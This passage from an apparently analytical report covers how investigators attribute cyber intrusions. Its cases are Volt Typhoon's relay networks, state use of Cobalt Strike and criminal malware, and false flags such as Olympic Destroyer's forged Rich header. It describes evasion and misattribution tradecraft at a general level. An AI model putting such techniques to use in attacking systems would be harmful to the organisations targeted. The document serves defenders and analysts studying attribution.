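The link to Volt Typhoon is weaker than some later references suggest. Black Lotus Labs attributed the attack to the group with only "moderate confidence", based on its tactics and techniques. The similarities include earlier zero-day attacks on IT providers and backdoors that run only in memory (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024). Versa said that an unnamed state group had used the flaw "at least once", according to The Record's *China’s Volt Typhoon reportedly targets US internet providers using Versa zero-day*. Yet MITRE's *Versa Director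 Zero Day Exploitation* attributes the campaign to Volt Typhoon without qualification.

Using this case to show that Volt Typhoon has advanced tools is also partly circular, because a history of zero-day attacks was one reason for blaming the group. The CISA advisory reduces this problem because it made the general claim before the Versa attack.

More evidence came in October 2026, when Black Lotus Labs described a relay network it calls Silent Train, which it says Volt Typhoon had used for about three years for its most sensitive work. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026), the group used it to exploit zero-days in four network or device management products, including Versa Director, and possibly in a fifth. Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*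 reports that the suspected fifth campaign had more than thirty victims. The group used free relay programs alongside these expensive zero-days, so its tools would have looked ordinary or advanced depending on which ones an investigator found.

The attribution is still unsettled, as one of the four flaws shows. In February 2026, Cisco's researchers tied attacks on a Cisco network controller to a cluster they called UAT-8616 and found evidence going back to 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actor leveraged Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 (CVE-2026-20127)* (2026). In October they described a cluster called UAT-11473 that had exploited the same flaw and whose servers and relays overlap considerably with Silent Train's. The two labels may refer to one group. If two groups had the same zero-day, its use would still suggest a capable attacker but wouldn't identify which one.

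If even part of this attribution is correct, the group had advanced capabilities that a victim of one of its simpler break-ins would not have seen. This fits the view that an attack's methods show only the minimum an attacker can do. It also gives some support to the view that a capable intruder will reveal more when ordinary tools aren't enough. Volt Typhoon seems to have saved its zero-days for management systems, where one break-in could give access to the networks of many customers. Nobody can say exactly how often it used them, because the researchers couldn't always tell whether an attack relayed through Silent Train had exploited a known flaw or an unknown one.

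The Versa attack also shows how an advanced operation can look simple to the final victim. The zero-day and VersaMem leave traces only on the provider's server. If the hackers steal a password from that server and use it to enter a customer's network, the customer sees only a valid login. The AI company whose intruder had an employee's password could be in this position. Its investigators would need to find out where the password came from, and the evidence might be in the records of an IT contractor that doesn't know it was hacked.

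### Criminals, and China's explanation

Living off the land isn't evidence of a state attacker either. Ransomware gangs also use stolen accounts and their victims' administrative software, because then they don't have to get malware past antivirus programs. CISA said its guidance on detecting the method applied "regardless of threat actor".

The method doesn't distinguish one state group from another either. In October 2026, American and allied agencies accused a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, of supporting hackers who also live off the land and use large networks of hijacked devices. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* reports that the hackers' methods resemble those of Flax Typhoon, a different Chinese group.

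China denies involvement in the Volt Typhoon intrusions and claimed in 2024 that a ransomware group was responsible. When the United States accused another group in August 2026, China's embassy in Washington responded more generally that the Chinese government "firmly opposes and combats all forms of cyberattacks", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*.

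The method of an individual intrusion doesn't, by itself, rule out the ransomware claim. A gang could have exploited the same old firewall flaw, stolen the same passwords and hidden behind the same kind of router. The intruders' behaviour over time is much harder to explain as the work of a gang. A gang would have had to keep its access to some networks for at least five years, repeatedly renew its passwords and study water and power controls without collecting a ransom. It would also have had to prefer victims of military importance. According to Black Lotus Labs, the attacks through Silent Train concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major bases, defence contractors and communications links to the Pacific.

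These facts are strong evidence that the attacker was not an ordinary ransomware gang, but by themselves they are weaker evidence that it was China, since another state could want the same access. Lumen's work offers some check on the American government's account because the company can observe internet traffic itself, although it also shares information with that government.

Most of this evidence comes from comparing many victims. A small water company that found one suspicious login couldn't have seen that the same intruders were also in telephone and power companies near military bases. The agencies could, and they based their conclusion about the group's aim partly on its choice of targets. An AI company investigating its own network is more like the water company, unless it shares what it finds.

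### The campaign up to October 2026

In December 2023, the FBI removed hundreds of routers from the network that Volt Typhoon had been using. SC Media's *Volt Typhoon fails to revive botnet after FBI takedown* reports that the group tried to rebuild it and Lumen blocked the connections. But the group had started building Silent Train at around the same time, and used it much more after the takedown. Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024) reports that researchers at another company, SecurityScorecard, also found that the group had quickly set up new servers for its old network.

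Silent Train was harder to trace than the earlier network because the group kept taking it apart. A session passed through as many as six hijacked home and office devices and lasted about four hours on average, after which the operators removed their files from the devices. Michael Horka, who led the research, told NPR that the search often felt like "a wild goose chase" (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*). His team eventually found that although the individual devices kept changing, each model tended to keep the same job. For example, modems from the Brazilian manufacturer Intelbras served only as relays in the middle, while certain Netgear routers were the last stop before an American victim. These habits were recognisable, but a company that could see only its own end of the connection would have had little chance of finding them.

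Officials and researchers disagree about how well the campaign has gone. In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the NSA said the group had wanted to stay quietly in American networks and had "really failed", according to TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. She credited the agencies and private companies with finding the intruders and teaching others how to look for them. Her assessment is fair for the known victims. The same article reports that the group had access to a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for ten months in 2023 before losing it.

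Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, was much gloomier in early 2026. He said Volt Typhoon was still breaking into American infrastructure and that "we will never find" some of the compromised sites. He thought the largest electricity companies could detect the group, but many water companies would never be able to. Lee sells the kind of help he says they need, but Fitzsimmons, the energy official, was also worried in March 2026 that hackers were already waiting in infrastructure networks.

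The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, which carries Lee's comments, also reports that Dragos believes a separate team, which it calls SYLVANITE, breaks into some utilities and then hands the access to Volt Typhoon. If so, the flaw used to get in is evidence of the first team's abilities, and the years of staying hidden afterwards are evidence of the second's. An investigator who treated the two teams as one would describe an attacker that doesn't exist, although both might belong to the same state operation.

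The official warnings continued through 2026. *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the April advisory named Volt Typhoon among the groups hiding behind hijacked devices. In October, Chris Butera of CISA said that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing". He was speaking about these hackers in general, but the agencies had attributed the same aim to Volt Typhoon in 2024.

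By then, Lumen's monitoring of Silent Train had led to hundreds of warnings to victims over three years. This makes it hard to accept that the campaign had simply failed by 2025, even if defenders had removed the group from many networks. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) quotes Horka's warning that his team's observations were not "a complete census", because each chain of relays existed so briefly.

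## Cobalt Strike and criminal malware in state operations

Volt Typhoon usually left no malware for its victims to examine. Many other state groups do install hacking tools, but they choose ones that criminals also use. The best known is Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing program.

### How a testing program spread

Companies hire security specialists to break into their networks and report the weak points. The test is only useful if it resembles a real attack, so the testers need software that does what intruders do. MITRE ATT&CK's *Cobalt Strike* (2017) describes a commercial remote access tool whose functions cover the full range of tactics in MITRE's catalogue. The tester places a small program called Beacon on one of the client's computers, where it contacts the tester's server at intervals that can vary at random and carries out the instructions it receives. Beacon can record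 keystrokes, take screenshots, collect passwords and help the tester move to other machines.

All of this is as useful to a real intruder. Cobalt Strike came out in 2012, and TechTarget reports that criminals have abused "cracked" copies, which work without a valid licence, ever since. Europol, quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation Morpheus took down 593 Cobalt Strike servers used by threat actors*, says that criminals made these copies from stolen older versions. Britain's National Crime Agency says criminals have downloaded such copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s. The legal product comes with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use it well.

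Besides Sandworm, APT29 and FIN7, MITRE's entry on Cobalt Strike lists APT41, the ransomware gangs Black Basta, BlackByte, Play and Qilin, and APT40, which American agencies link to China's Ministry of State Security. State services could presumably write similar tools, and some do. But Cobalt Strike already worked, and once enough criminals had adopted it, state groups could use it to blend in with them.

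### The expendable part of the SolarWinds attack

APT29 used Cobalt Strike in the SolarWinds operation of 2020, after gaining access in an unusual way, through a backdoor in a software update. About 18,000 organisations downloaded the update, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Releases New Info on SolarWinds Attack Chain*, but the attackers were interested in only a few of them. In January 2021, Microsoft published a detailed account of what happened on the machines the attackers chose.

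The backdoor stayed dormant for at least two weeks. After first contacting its operators, it did little on most machines, but on those that interested them it delivered a second program, which unpacked Cobalt Strike in the computer's memory. The attackers launched this program in a way that made it seem unconnected to the SolarWinds software, then removed the traces. The backdoor would probably survive even if a defender found and deleted Cobalt Strike. Microsoft concluded that the attackers considered the backdoor too valuable to lose.

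Microsoft estimated that the SolarWinds hackers spent about a month choosing victims and preparing copies of Cobalt Strike, and started working inside the victims' networks as early as May. In June the hackers removed their code from the system SolarWinds used to build its software, perhaps because they already had enough targets.

A victim who found only Cobalt Strike could not tell whether a state or a ransomware gang had left it. To learn more, the victim had to look at how the attackers had prepared the tool and what they did with it.

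### What a shared program still gives away

Each copy of Cobalt Strike carries a watermark, a number associated with its licence. In principle, a watermark can lead to a buyer or link two intrusions. But if many criminals download the same stolen copy, they may all have the same watermark, and an intruder who can alter the number can use it to mislead investigators. In the SolarWinds case, no two copies that Microsoft examined shared a watermark, although all the numbers started with 3. That pattern might help investigators recognise another copy from the same source, but it doesn't identify the source.

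The operator also chooses how Beacon's traffic looks, using a set of server settings called a profile. Investigators can use an unusual profile to link one intrusion to another. But Unit 42 reported in July 2024 that attackers were reusing profiles that others had posted publicly, so unrelated attackers who copied the same one could look like a single group. The SolarWinds attackers gave their copies of Beacon different settings, file names and command-and-control addresses, so that one group's work could look like several unrelated infections.

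Microsoft thought the attackers varied their copies of Cobalt Strike to stop a victim from using one infected machine to find the rest, and to stop victims from helping each other by sharing what they had found. It called the variation "an incredible effort normally not seen with other adversaries". That effort is evidence of a patient and well-staffed attacker, and anyone who recorded only that the tool was Cobalt Strike would have missed it. It is weaker evidence than it was in 2021 if attackers can now automate the preparation, because a program can produce many more variations with little extra work.

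A server's registration and hosting records can make a state attacker look like a criminal. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that Sandworm has used hosting from a supplier known as "yalishanda", who advertises to criminals. Turla, another Russian state group, spent very little to re-register expired web addresses that had once controlled Andromeda, a common criminal program of the early 2010s. This gave it access to computers that were still infected. An investigator who looked up one of those addresses in 2022 would have found that it had been used for ordinary crime for years.

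Working hours can be just as confusing. The SolarWinds attackers placed their Cobalt Strike loaders on victims' machines between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC. In summer, that is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in London and 11 a.m. to 8 p.m. in Moscow. An analyst who assumed normal office hours would have placed the attackers in Britain. The attackers may have started late or chosen hours that suited the job.

The dates inside the files were less reliable still. Some parts were dated 2016 or 2017, which Microsoft thought was probably false. A few loaders had arrived on victims' machines before their stated build dates. Those dates can't establish when the attackers worked, but they show that somebody had tampered with them.

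The choice of victims is harder to fake. The SolarWinds attackers chose a small number of their 18,000 possible targets and sought information from them. A gang with the same access would have had good reason to extort as many as it could. But an individual victim can't see this pattern.

What the intruder looked for is often the best evidence a victim has. Somebody who goes straight to the backups and the insurance policy is probably preparing a ransom demand, while somebody who reads diplomatic correspondence for months is probably a spy. But Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's research arm, thinks that in some cases in 2025 criminals collected valuable information during an attack and could have sold it to spies. An intruder who heads for model weights could also be either, since a state might want to use them and a gang might want to sell them.

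### The 2024 crackdown and its effects

In April 2023, Fortra, the company that owns Cobalt Strike, began a joint campaign against cracked copies with Microsoft and an American body through which health organisations share security information. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes legal and technical action to remove them. In the last week of June 2024, the National Crime Agency and police forces from six other countries, with help from Europol and several security companies, acted against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week they had taken down 593, or 86%.

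In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. According to Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 web addresses, and newly detected copies now lasted on average less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. A large fall is plausible after so many takedowns, but Fortra has an obvious interest in announcing one, and it gave no underlying count. The figure also covers only copies that were detected, so it would fall if attackers hid their servers better.

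Cobalt Strike is still in use. MITRE's entry on it cites research from October 2025 on its use by the Qilin ransomware gang. No single successor stands out in the public cases. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal Use of Uncommon Tools by Fog Ransomware* describes an attack whose tools included Adaptix C2, which gave the intruders lasting covert control, and a program that received its instructions through Google Sheets and SharePoint. Symantec, the security company that investigated, suspected that the attackers were mainly spies who used the ransomware as cover and as a second source of income.

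Cisco Talos often found the remote-control programs DCRAT and Remcos in operations against Ukraine in 2025, along with Smoke Loader, which installs other malware. Talos says none of the three is used exclusively by Russian groups. The Iranian state group MuddyWater used AnyDesk and DWAgent in early 2026. These are remote-support programs that an IT department might install itself, so using them comes close to living off the land.

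This variety makes intruders harder to notice, because defenders can't just watch for one well-known product, but it could make some intruders easier to identify. If only four groups use a program, finding it narrows the search much more than finding Cobalt Strike does. That advantage will last only while the program stays unpopular.

### States that buy, rent or take over

Sandworm has bought tools on the criminal market for years. Google says the group "almost certainly" gets the tools it uses most often from a mix of Russian companies and criminal marketplaces. In 2022 and 2023, Sandworm attacked victims in Ukraine and Poland with Rhadamanthys, a program that criminals use to steal passwords. In one campaign, it emailed a Ukrainian drone manufacturer and used Smoke Loader to install Rhadamanthys. Both programs were ordinary criminal software, but the choice of target was the clue that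 this might be a state operation.

Sandworm used criminal malware before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and used it more afterward. When the group cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in late 2015, it used a modified version of BlackEnergy. BlackEnergy began as a program for flooding websites with traffic, and criminals sold later versions of it.

States can also buy the access itself. In late 2021, Google reported that APT29 had entered European organisations with stolen login details. Cryptbot, a criminal password-stealing program, had infected some of a target's computers shortly before the attackers obtained a token for the target's Microsoft accounts. Google thinks APT29 probably bought the details from whoever ran Cryptbot. If the AI company whose intruder used an engineer's password finds a common password stealer on the engineer's laptop, it has probably learned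 how the password was stolen, but it still doesn't know who used it.

In December 2024, Microsoft described an even more indirect method used by Secret Blizzard, its name for a group that roughly corresponds to Turla. CISA says the group belongs to Russia's Federal Security Service, the FSB. In March and April 2024, Secret Blizzard reached devices associated with the Ukrainian military through Amadey, a criminal program that had infected computers around the world. Criminals mostly use Amadey to install software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

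Secret Blizzard first used Amadey to get its own code onto the machines. It then ran a survey program on the more promising ones, such as devices connected through Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukrainian troops use at the front. The group installed its own backdoors, Tavdig and KazuarV2, only if a device still looked interesting. Microsoft couldn't tell whether Secret Blizzard had rented Amadey or broken into its control system. The group's code had to contact Secret Blizzard's own server, which suggests that the group didn't directly control the criminals' server.

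Early in such an intrusion, a victim would see a common nuisance infection. The custom backdoors that point to a state arrive later. Microsoft's antivirus program was switched off on several of the devices, so the company noticed the backdoors only weeks or months after the first infection. A security team that removed Amadey and closed the case might never have looked for them. Microsoft thinks the method works less well against well-defended networks, where defenders are more likely to catch one of the two intruders and clean up after both.

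Google could not independently confirm the Amadey case, but it had seen Turla do something similar with Andromeda. The criminal Andromeda infections were spread across many kinds of victims, and Google found Turla's own malware only in Ukraine.

RomCom, the criminal group that took up spying on Ukraine, still commits crimes for money as well. Google doesn't know exactly how the group is connected with the Russian state. Help Net Security's *Russia-linked hackers intensify attacks as global APT activity shifts* reports that in mid-2025 RomCom used a zero-day in WinRAR, a file-compression program, against financial, manufacturing, defence and logistics companies in Europe and Canada. A logistics company that correctly identified RomCom would still have to work out whether the group wanted money or shipping records related to Ukraine.

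MuddyWater has also used CastleRAT, a remote-control program from the criminal underground, according to several research teams cited by the security news site The Hacker News. When the group posed as a ransomware gang in early 2026, the security company Rapid7 linked it to the attack partly through a code-signing certificate, which identifies a program's publisher. MuddyWater had signed earlier malware with the same certificate. A shared certificate is usually better evidence than a shared tool, but it isn't conclusive. According to Google, APT41 stole certificates that other Chinese groups later used.

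### Why a state would use a criminal's tools

Researchers generally give four reasons why state hackers use Cobalt Strike and criminal malware: the tools are cheap, they are available immediately, they hide the user's identity, and the state loses little if somebody exposes them. The table separates what investigators have observed from what they infer about motives.

| Motive | Observed | Inferred |
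|---|---|---|
| Cost | State groups use programs that criminals sell | Buying costs less than building, and tight budgets encourage it |
| Speed | Sandworm used more criminal tools after the 2022 invasion | It needed working tools at short notice |
| Deniability | The purchased tools also appear in unrelated crimes | The groups chose them partly to confuse investigators |
| No loss on exposure | The SolarWinds attackers kept Cobalt Strike separate from their backdoor | They expected to lose one and wanted to keep the other |

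The last motive has the best evidence. The SolarWinds attackers went to considerable trouble over that separation, which is hard to explain unless they thought somebody might find Cobalt Strike. With bought malware, the same motive follows from economics.

Cost and speed are reasonable guesses. In Google's assessment, limited resources and the demands of the war contributed to the change, but Google gives no prices. Even a wealthy state might buy a program because its developers are busy.

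The evidence is weaker for deniability, the motive people mention most readily. Google says only that these tools "may assist in complicating attribution efforts". Secret Blizzard followed the criminal infection with its own backdoors, which are far more recognisable than Amadey, and this suggests that avoiding blame was not its main aim. It may have wanted easy access to Ukrainian devices and regarded any confusion as a bonus. Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point, speaking about Iranian groups, likewise mentioned flexibility and savings on development before attribution.

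### Criminals with espionage tools

Criminals also use state hackers' tools, which can make a criminal look like a state. In February 2025, Symantec's *China-linked Espionage Tools Used in Ransomware Attacks* described an attacker who began breaking into government bodies in southeastern Europe and Southeast Asia in July 2024. The attacker used a version of PlugX, a backdoor that isn't publicly available and that Symantec associates only with Chinese spies. In these intrusions, the attacker seemed interested only in keeping access.

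In late November 2024, an attacker used the same toolset against a medium-sized software company in South Asia. This time the attacker locked the company's computers with ransomware called RA World and demanded $2 million, or $1 million if the company paid within three days. The spying on governments continued, with an attack on another ministry in January 2025.

Symantec thought the attacker was most likely somebody, perhaps one person, using their employer's toolkit to make money on the side. It doubted that the ransomware was a cover for espionage because the ransomware hid the espionage tools poorly, the victim had no obvious strategic value, and the attacker spent time corresponding with the victim about payment.

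Symantec hesitated over this conclusion because it knew of no similar history among China's spies. That is surprising, since APT41 has a long record of crime for profit, including ransomware attacks, which Google Threat Intelligence Group described in the same month. This record makes the conclusion more believable than Symantec suggested. Someone else could also have obtained a leaked copy of the toolset, which would explain the files, though Symantec doesn't discuss this possibility.

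If Symantec is right, the case is hard to place on RAND's scale. The tools came from an organisation that might well run OC4 operations, but the operation against the software company may have been the work of one person who had no state support and wanted to hide it from their employer. Judged by its resources, as RAND's definitions require, the operation might belong in OC2, and an investigator who judged it by its malware would have placed it two categories too high.

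State hackers may also sell their access instead of using it themselves. In August 2024, the FBI and two other American agencies said that an Iranian group had broken into organisations and helped ransomware affiliates extort them in return for a percentage of the proceeds. Affiliates rent a gang's software and share what they make with the gang. The agencies thought the Iranian government probably hadn't approved this. Google, which calls the group UNC757, couldn't confirm the arrangement, but had earlier suspected the group of offering access for sale on a criminal forum.

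One example is Coruna, a collection of attacks on iPhones that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in March 2026. It contained 23 exploits, pieces of code that each take advantage of a software flaw, arranged in five complete sequences for taking over a phone. Some of the exploits used techniques that weren't publicly known. Google saw three attackers use Coruna during 2025. In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets. By July, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on websites that Ukrainians visited. Later, a criminal group operating from China used the whole kit in broad campaigns to make money.

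Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one user to the next, but suspects an active market. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) reports that the mobile security company iVerify sees similarities between the kit and tools developed by groups affiliated with the American government. iVerify also calls the kit's use the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones. The similarities don't prove who wrote Coruna, since one developer can imitate or reuse another's code.

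Coruna weakens the idea that an attacker's methods at least show their minimum capability. Whoever wrote it had to be very capable, but its last known users may only have needed to find someone to sell it to them. The kit had also lost value with age. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that the kit worked on versions of iPhone software up to one from December 2023, and that Apple had fixed most and possibly all of the flaws it exploited. Some of those flaws were zero-days when earlier attackers used them, but by the time the criminals had the kit, they were attacking people who hadn't updated their phones.

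An investigator therefore needs to know when an attacker used a flaw as well as how hard it was to find. An attack that used the flaw before outsiders knew of it still suggests money, skill or a very good supplier, but the same attack two years later may not suggest any of them. Coruna doesn't seem to be unique. Fifteen days after its report on Coruna, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another about DarkSword, a separate sequence of iPhone exploits that several groups had adopted.

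### How much evidence sharing destroys

In the earlier example, criminals carried out forty of the fifty intrusions and states carried out ten. Suppose that half of each kind involve Cobalt Strike. An investigator who finds it is then dealing with one of twenty criminal intrusions or one of five state ones. The odds that the intruder is a criminal are 4:1, the same as before the discovery.

Suppose that one of the twenty criminal intruders and two of the five state intruders prepared a different copy and server for every machine, as the SolarWinds attackers did. If the investigator finds this preparation, the odds become 2:1 in favour of a state. If the investigator looks properly and doesn't find it, nineteen criminals and three state intruders remain, so the odds of a criminal rise only to a little over 6:1. These proportions are invented, but they illustrate how the way an intruder uses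 a tool can be informative even when the tool itself is useless as evidence.

Analysts cannot tell from an unmodified, widely copied program which of its thousands of possible users deployed it. Most of the useful evidence is elsewhere and harder to get. In the SolarWinds case, it was in the differences between machines, which a victim could compare only after finding several affected ones. In Secret Blizzard's case, it was in the backdoors deployed after Amadey. When Turla used Andromeda, it was in the pattern of victims, which Google could see but an individual victim could not.

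If the AI company finds Cobalt Strike on the engineer's laptop, this should hardly change its view of whether the intruder is a criminal or a state. The company can learn more by preserving the program and its settings, checking for an earlier infection that might have supplied the password, and finding out which files the intruder opened. It can also share its findings with researchers who have seen other victims. Deleting the program as soon as the antivirus software flags it will destroy much of this evidence and may leave a second backdoor in place.

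## False flags, from Olympic Destroyer to states posing as ransomware gangs

Cobalt Strike and bought malware hide a state's involvement mainly because many other people use them. Some state hackers go further and plant evidence against someone else. The best-documented example is Olympic Destroyer, a program that attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The program contained a forged trace that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged officers of Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit, with the attack.

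### The attack on the opening ceremony

The attack took place on 9 February 2018, the day of the opening ceremony. *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, reports that display monitors and Wi-Fi stopped working and the Olympics website went down, so visitors couldn't print their tickets. The malware also disabled gates and lifts at several ski resorts. The disruption was temporary, but Kaspersky thought the malware was capable of far worse.

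The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko* (2020), gives a much fuller account of the break-in. According to the prosecutors, the attackers were inside the network of one of the Games' IT suppliers by 21 December 2017. They stole passwords with a free tool, took over an administrator's account in January, and then collected passwords from more than 16,000 of the supplier's computers and servers. They uploaded Olympic Destroyer at 6:24 p.m. on the evening of the ceremony and set it off during the event, at 7:42 p.m. They also reached 30 computers belonging to the organising committee through a second supplier.

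The program collected usernames and passwords from each computer it reached, added them to its own file, and spread by using the growing list to log in to other computers. It also deleted files, forced computers to shut down, and interfered with a Windows encryption feature so that they wouldn't restart properly.

### Suspects in three countries

Within days, different research teams had attributed the malware to Russia, China and North Korea. Later that month, Cisco Talos reviewed the evidence for each attribution and concluded that it was contradictory and couldn't establish who was responsible.

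The North Korean suspect was Lazarus, specifically its offshoot Bluenoroff, which had attacked a bank in Bangladesh. Olympic Destroyer looked for a file whose name resembled those in the bank malware. Both programs also destroyed large files by wiping only the first 4,096 bytes, a method Talos considered unique to the two. But descriptions of the file names and the wiping method were already public, so anyone could have copied them.

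Intezer Labs, a company that specialises in recognising reused code, identified the Chinese suspects. It found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by the group APT3, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had only ever seen in malware from another group, APT10. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted in Olympic Destroyer Malware* adds a third Chinese group, APT12, to Intezer's list. Talos could not easily explain the key-generating function and said it might be a vital clue. If the later charges against Sandworm are correct, code that specialists considered unique to APT10 had turned up in another group's malware.

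The evidence pointing to Russia was Olympic Destroyer's resemblance to NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in June 2017. Both programs used code derived from Mimikatz, spread through the same legitimate Windows functions, and passed stolen passwords between their components in the same way. Olympic Destroyer also contained fragments of EternalBlue, a publicly available exploit that NotPetya had used. It loaded these fragments but never used them. Talos thought the author had probably included them to mislead analysts, though they could also have been left over from an unfinished feature. SecurityWeek reported that the malware spread through a related exploit, EternalRomance, but Talos said it did not use that exploit.

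In hindsight, the resemblance to NotPetya was the useful clue. The indictment attributes both programs to Sandworm and says that two officers worked on both. But in February 2018, an analyst who had only the code couldn't have known to trust that clue over the others.

The general reason, according to Talos, is that hackers, like other programmers, reuse each other's code, so two unrelated groups can produce similar malware without anyone intending to deceive. An attacker who does want to deceive can choose which similarities to add. Talos thought organisations with intercepted communications or human informants were the best placed to resolve such a case, but also the least likely to publish what they knew. It also worried that a guilty government could defend itself by quoting researchers who had honestly blamed someone else.

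### The forged build record

On 13 February, Kaspersky found what looked like much better evidence against Lazarus. It was in the Rich header, a small block of data near the beginning of most Windows programs built with Microsoft's standard tools. Kaspersky's *The devil’s in the Rich header* explains how the header is made. A compiler translates the programmer's source files, and a linker joins the results into one program. The linker also writes the header, which lists the tools that made the parts, with each tool's version and the number of parts it made. If the programmer wrote three files in C++, the list will include the C++ compiler and the number three. The linker scrambles the list slightly, and Microsoft has never published a description of it.

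Two programs with the same Rich header were probably built with the same tools, and perhaps by the same programmers. Kaspersky found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the component that deletes files, was identical to one in Bluenoroff's malware. The company had never seen that header in any other file, harmless or malicious.

Its researchers then checked whether the header matched the program. The header described a program built from three C++ files with Visual Studio 6, Microsoft's programming tools from the late 1990s, and some slightly newer libraries. This matched the Bluenoroff file exactly. But the Olympic Destroyer wiper referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it used a startup routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.

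The header therefore wrongly omitted the 2010 tools, which had clearly produced the program, and listed parts made with Visual Studio 6 that the program didn't contain. As a further test, Kaspersky reconstructed the wiper's code, built it with the 2010 tools and got a completely different header. It concluded that the only reasonable explanation was that somebody had copied the header from a Bluenoroff file.

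A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-checking website on the day of the attack, and its header appeared to be genuine. It shut computers down without the hour's wait built into the first copy. According to its internal timestamp, the attackers had built it at 10:42 that morning, after they had attacked hotels in Pyeongchang at around 9:00 GMT. Kaspersky thought they had made the second copy in a hurry and forgotten to add the fake header.

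The indictment gives this idea some support. It says the attackers launched the wiper in the IT supplier's network at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time, or 10:42 GMT. If the timestamp is in GMT, as Kaspersky assumed, it matches the alleged launch time to the minute. That makes it more believable, although timestamps are easy to fake, and the SolarWinds hackers seem to have done so.

Kaspersky's two publications describe its reasoning differently. The technical article says the match seemed "too good to be true" and felt like a false flag from the beginning. The press release says the match, together with other similarities, led the researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. They changed their minds because the motive didn't fit and because they found inconsistencies with Lazarus's usual methods at an affected site in South Korea. By that account, they began to doubt the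 file only after they had evidence from outside it. They had that evidence because they could examine an infected server at a hotel in Pyeongchang, which most analysts who studied the malware presumably couldn't do.

Copying a header takes little work. The harder part for the attackers was knowing that the header existed and guessing that a researcher would look at it, since Kaspersky knew of no earlier case in which anyone had used this evidence to identify an attacker. A forgery that passed Kaspersky's test would have taken more work, because the rest of the program would have had to match the header too.

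Nobody outside the operation knows for certain why the attackers chose to frame Lazarus. SecurityWeek mentions revenge as a possible motive, because Lazarus had once tried to make its own work look Russian. The attackers might also have been practising.

### What the prosecutors alleged

Kaspersky had shown that the header was fake, but not who had faked it. It noticed that the attackers used a privacy service and a hosting company that APT28, another Russian state group, had used before. Many other people use such services, and Kaspersky left the question open.

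On 15 October 2020, 32 months after the attack, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six alleged officers of GRU Unit 74455. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* identifies the unit as the group researchers call Sandworm. According to the indictment, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin wrote parts of Olympic Destroyer. In the months before the attack, the group studied samples of Lazarus's malware, including its wipers, to imitate them. Andrienko also worked on hiding some of the program's features from investigators and antivirus software.

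The indictment also suggests a motive. On 5 December 2017, the International Olympic Committee suspended Russia's Olympic committee over state-sponsored doping and barred Russian athletes from competing under their own flag. Prosecutors say preparations for the malware attack began the day before, and the officers had started work on deceptive emails to Olympic organisations a month earlier.

Much of this could not have come from studying the malware. The prosecutors know which officer drafted which email on which day. They say the group logged in to a server in Moscow shortly after the attack to look for news of its effects. They also connect the emails to the malware, because one officer created email accounts through infrastructure that the group used in the malware attack. The department thanked Google, Facebook, Cisco, the South Korean government and Britain's intelligence services,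 among others, for their help. Talos seems to have been right that the answer would come from organisations with evidence beyond the code.

The charges remain unproven, and the department notes that the defendants are presumed innocent. But its account is detailed and agrees with what Kaspersky had independently worked out about the forgery.

### States in criminal disguise

Olympic Destroyer's forged header made one state's attack look like another's. Less than eight months earlier, Sandworm had allegedly tried to pass off its NotPetya attack as the work of criminals. NotPetya reached its first victims through an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software, encrypted their files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. The attackers had modelled it on Petya, an existing ransomware program. Petya's victims could get their files back by paying, but NotPetya's operators had no way to decrypt anything.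 According to the indictment, three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion.

Hackers used the same disguise in Ukraine with WhisperGate, which appeared on 13 January 2022, six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion. Two days later, Microsoft reported that the program looked like ransomware but had no mechanism for recovering files, and that it couldn't connect the attack to any group it knew. CISA's *Microsoft Warns of Destructive Malware Targeting Ukrainian Organizations* (2022) called the ransom note "a ruse". In June 2023, 17 months after the attack, Microsoft's *Destructive malware targeting Ukrainian organizations* (2023) identified the attackers as a group sponsored by the GRU.

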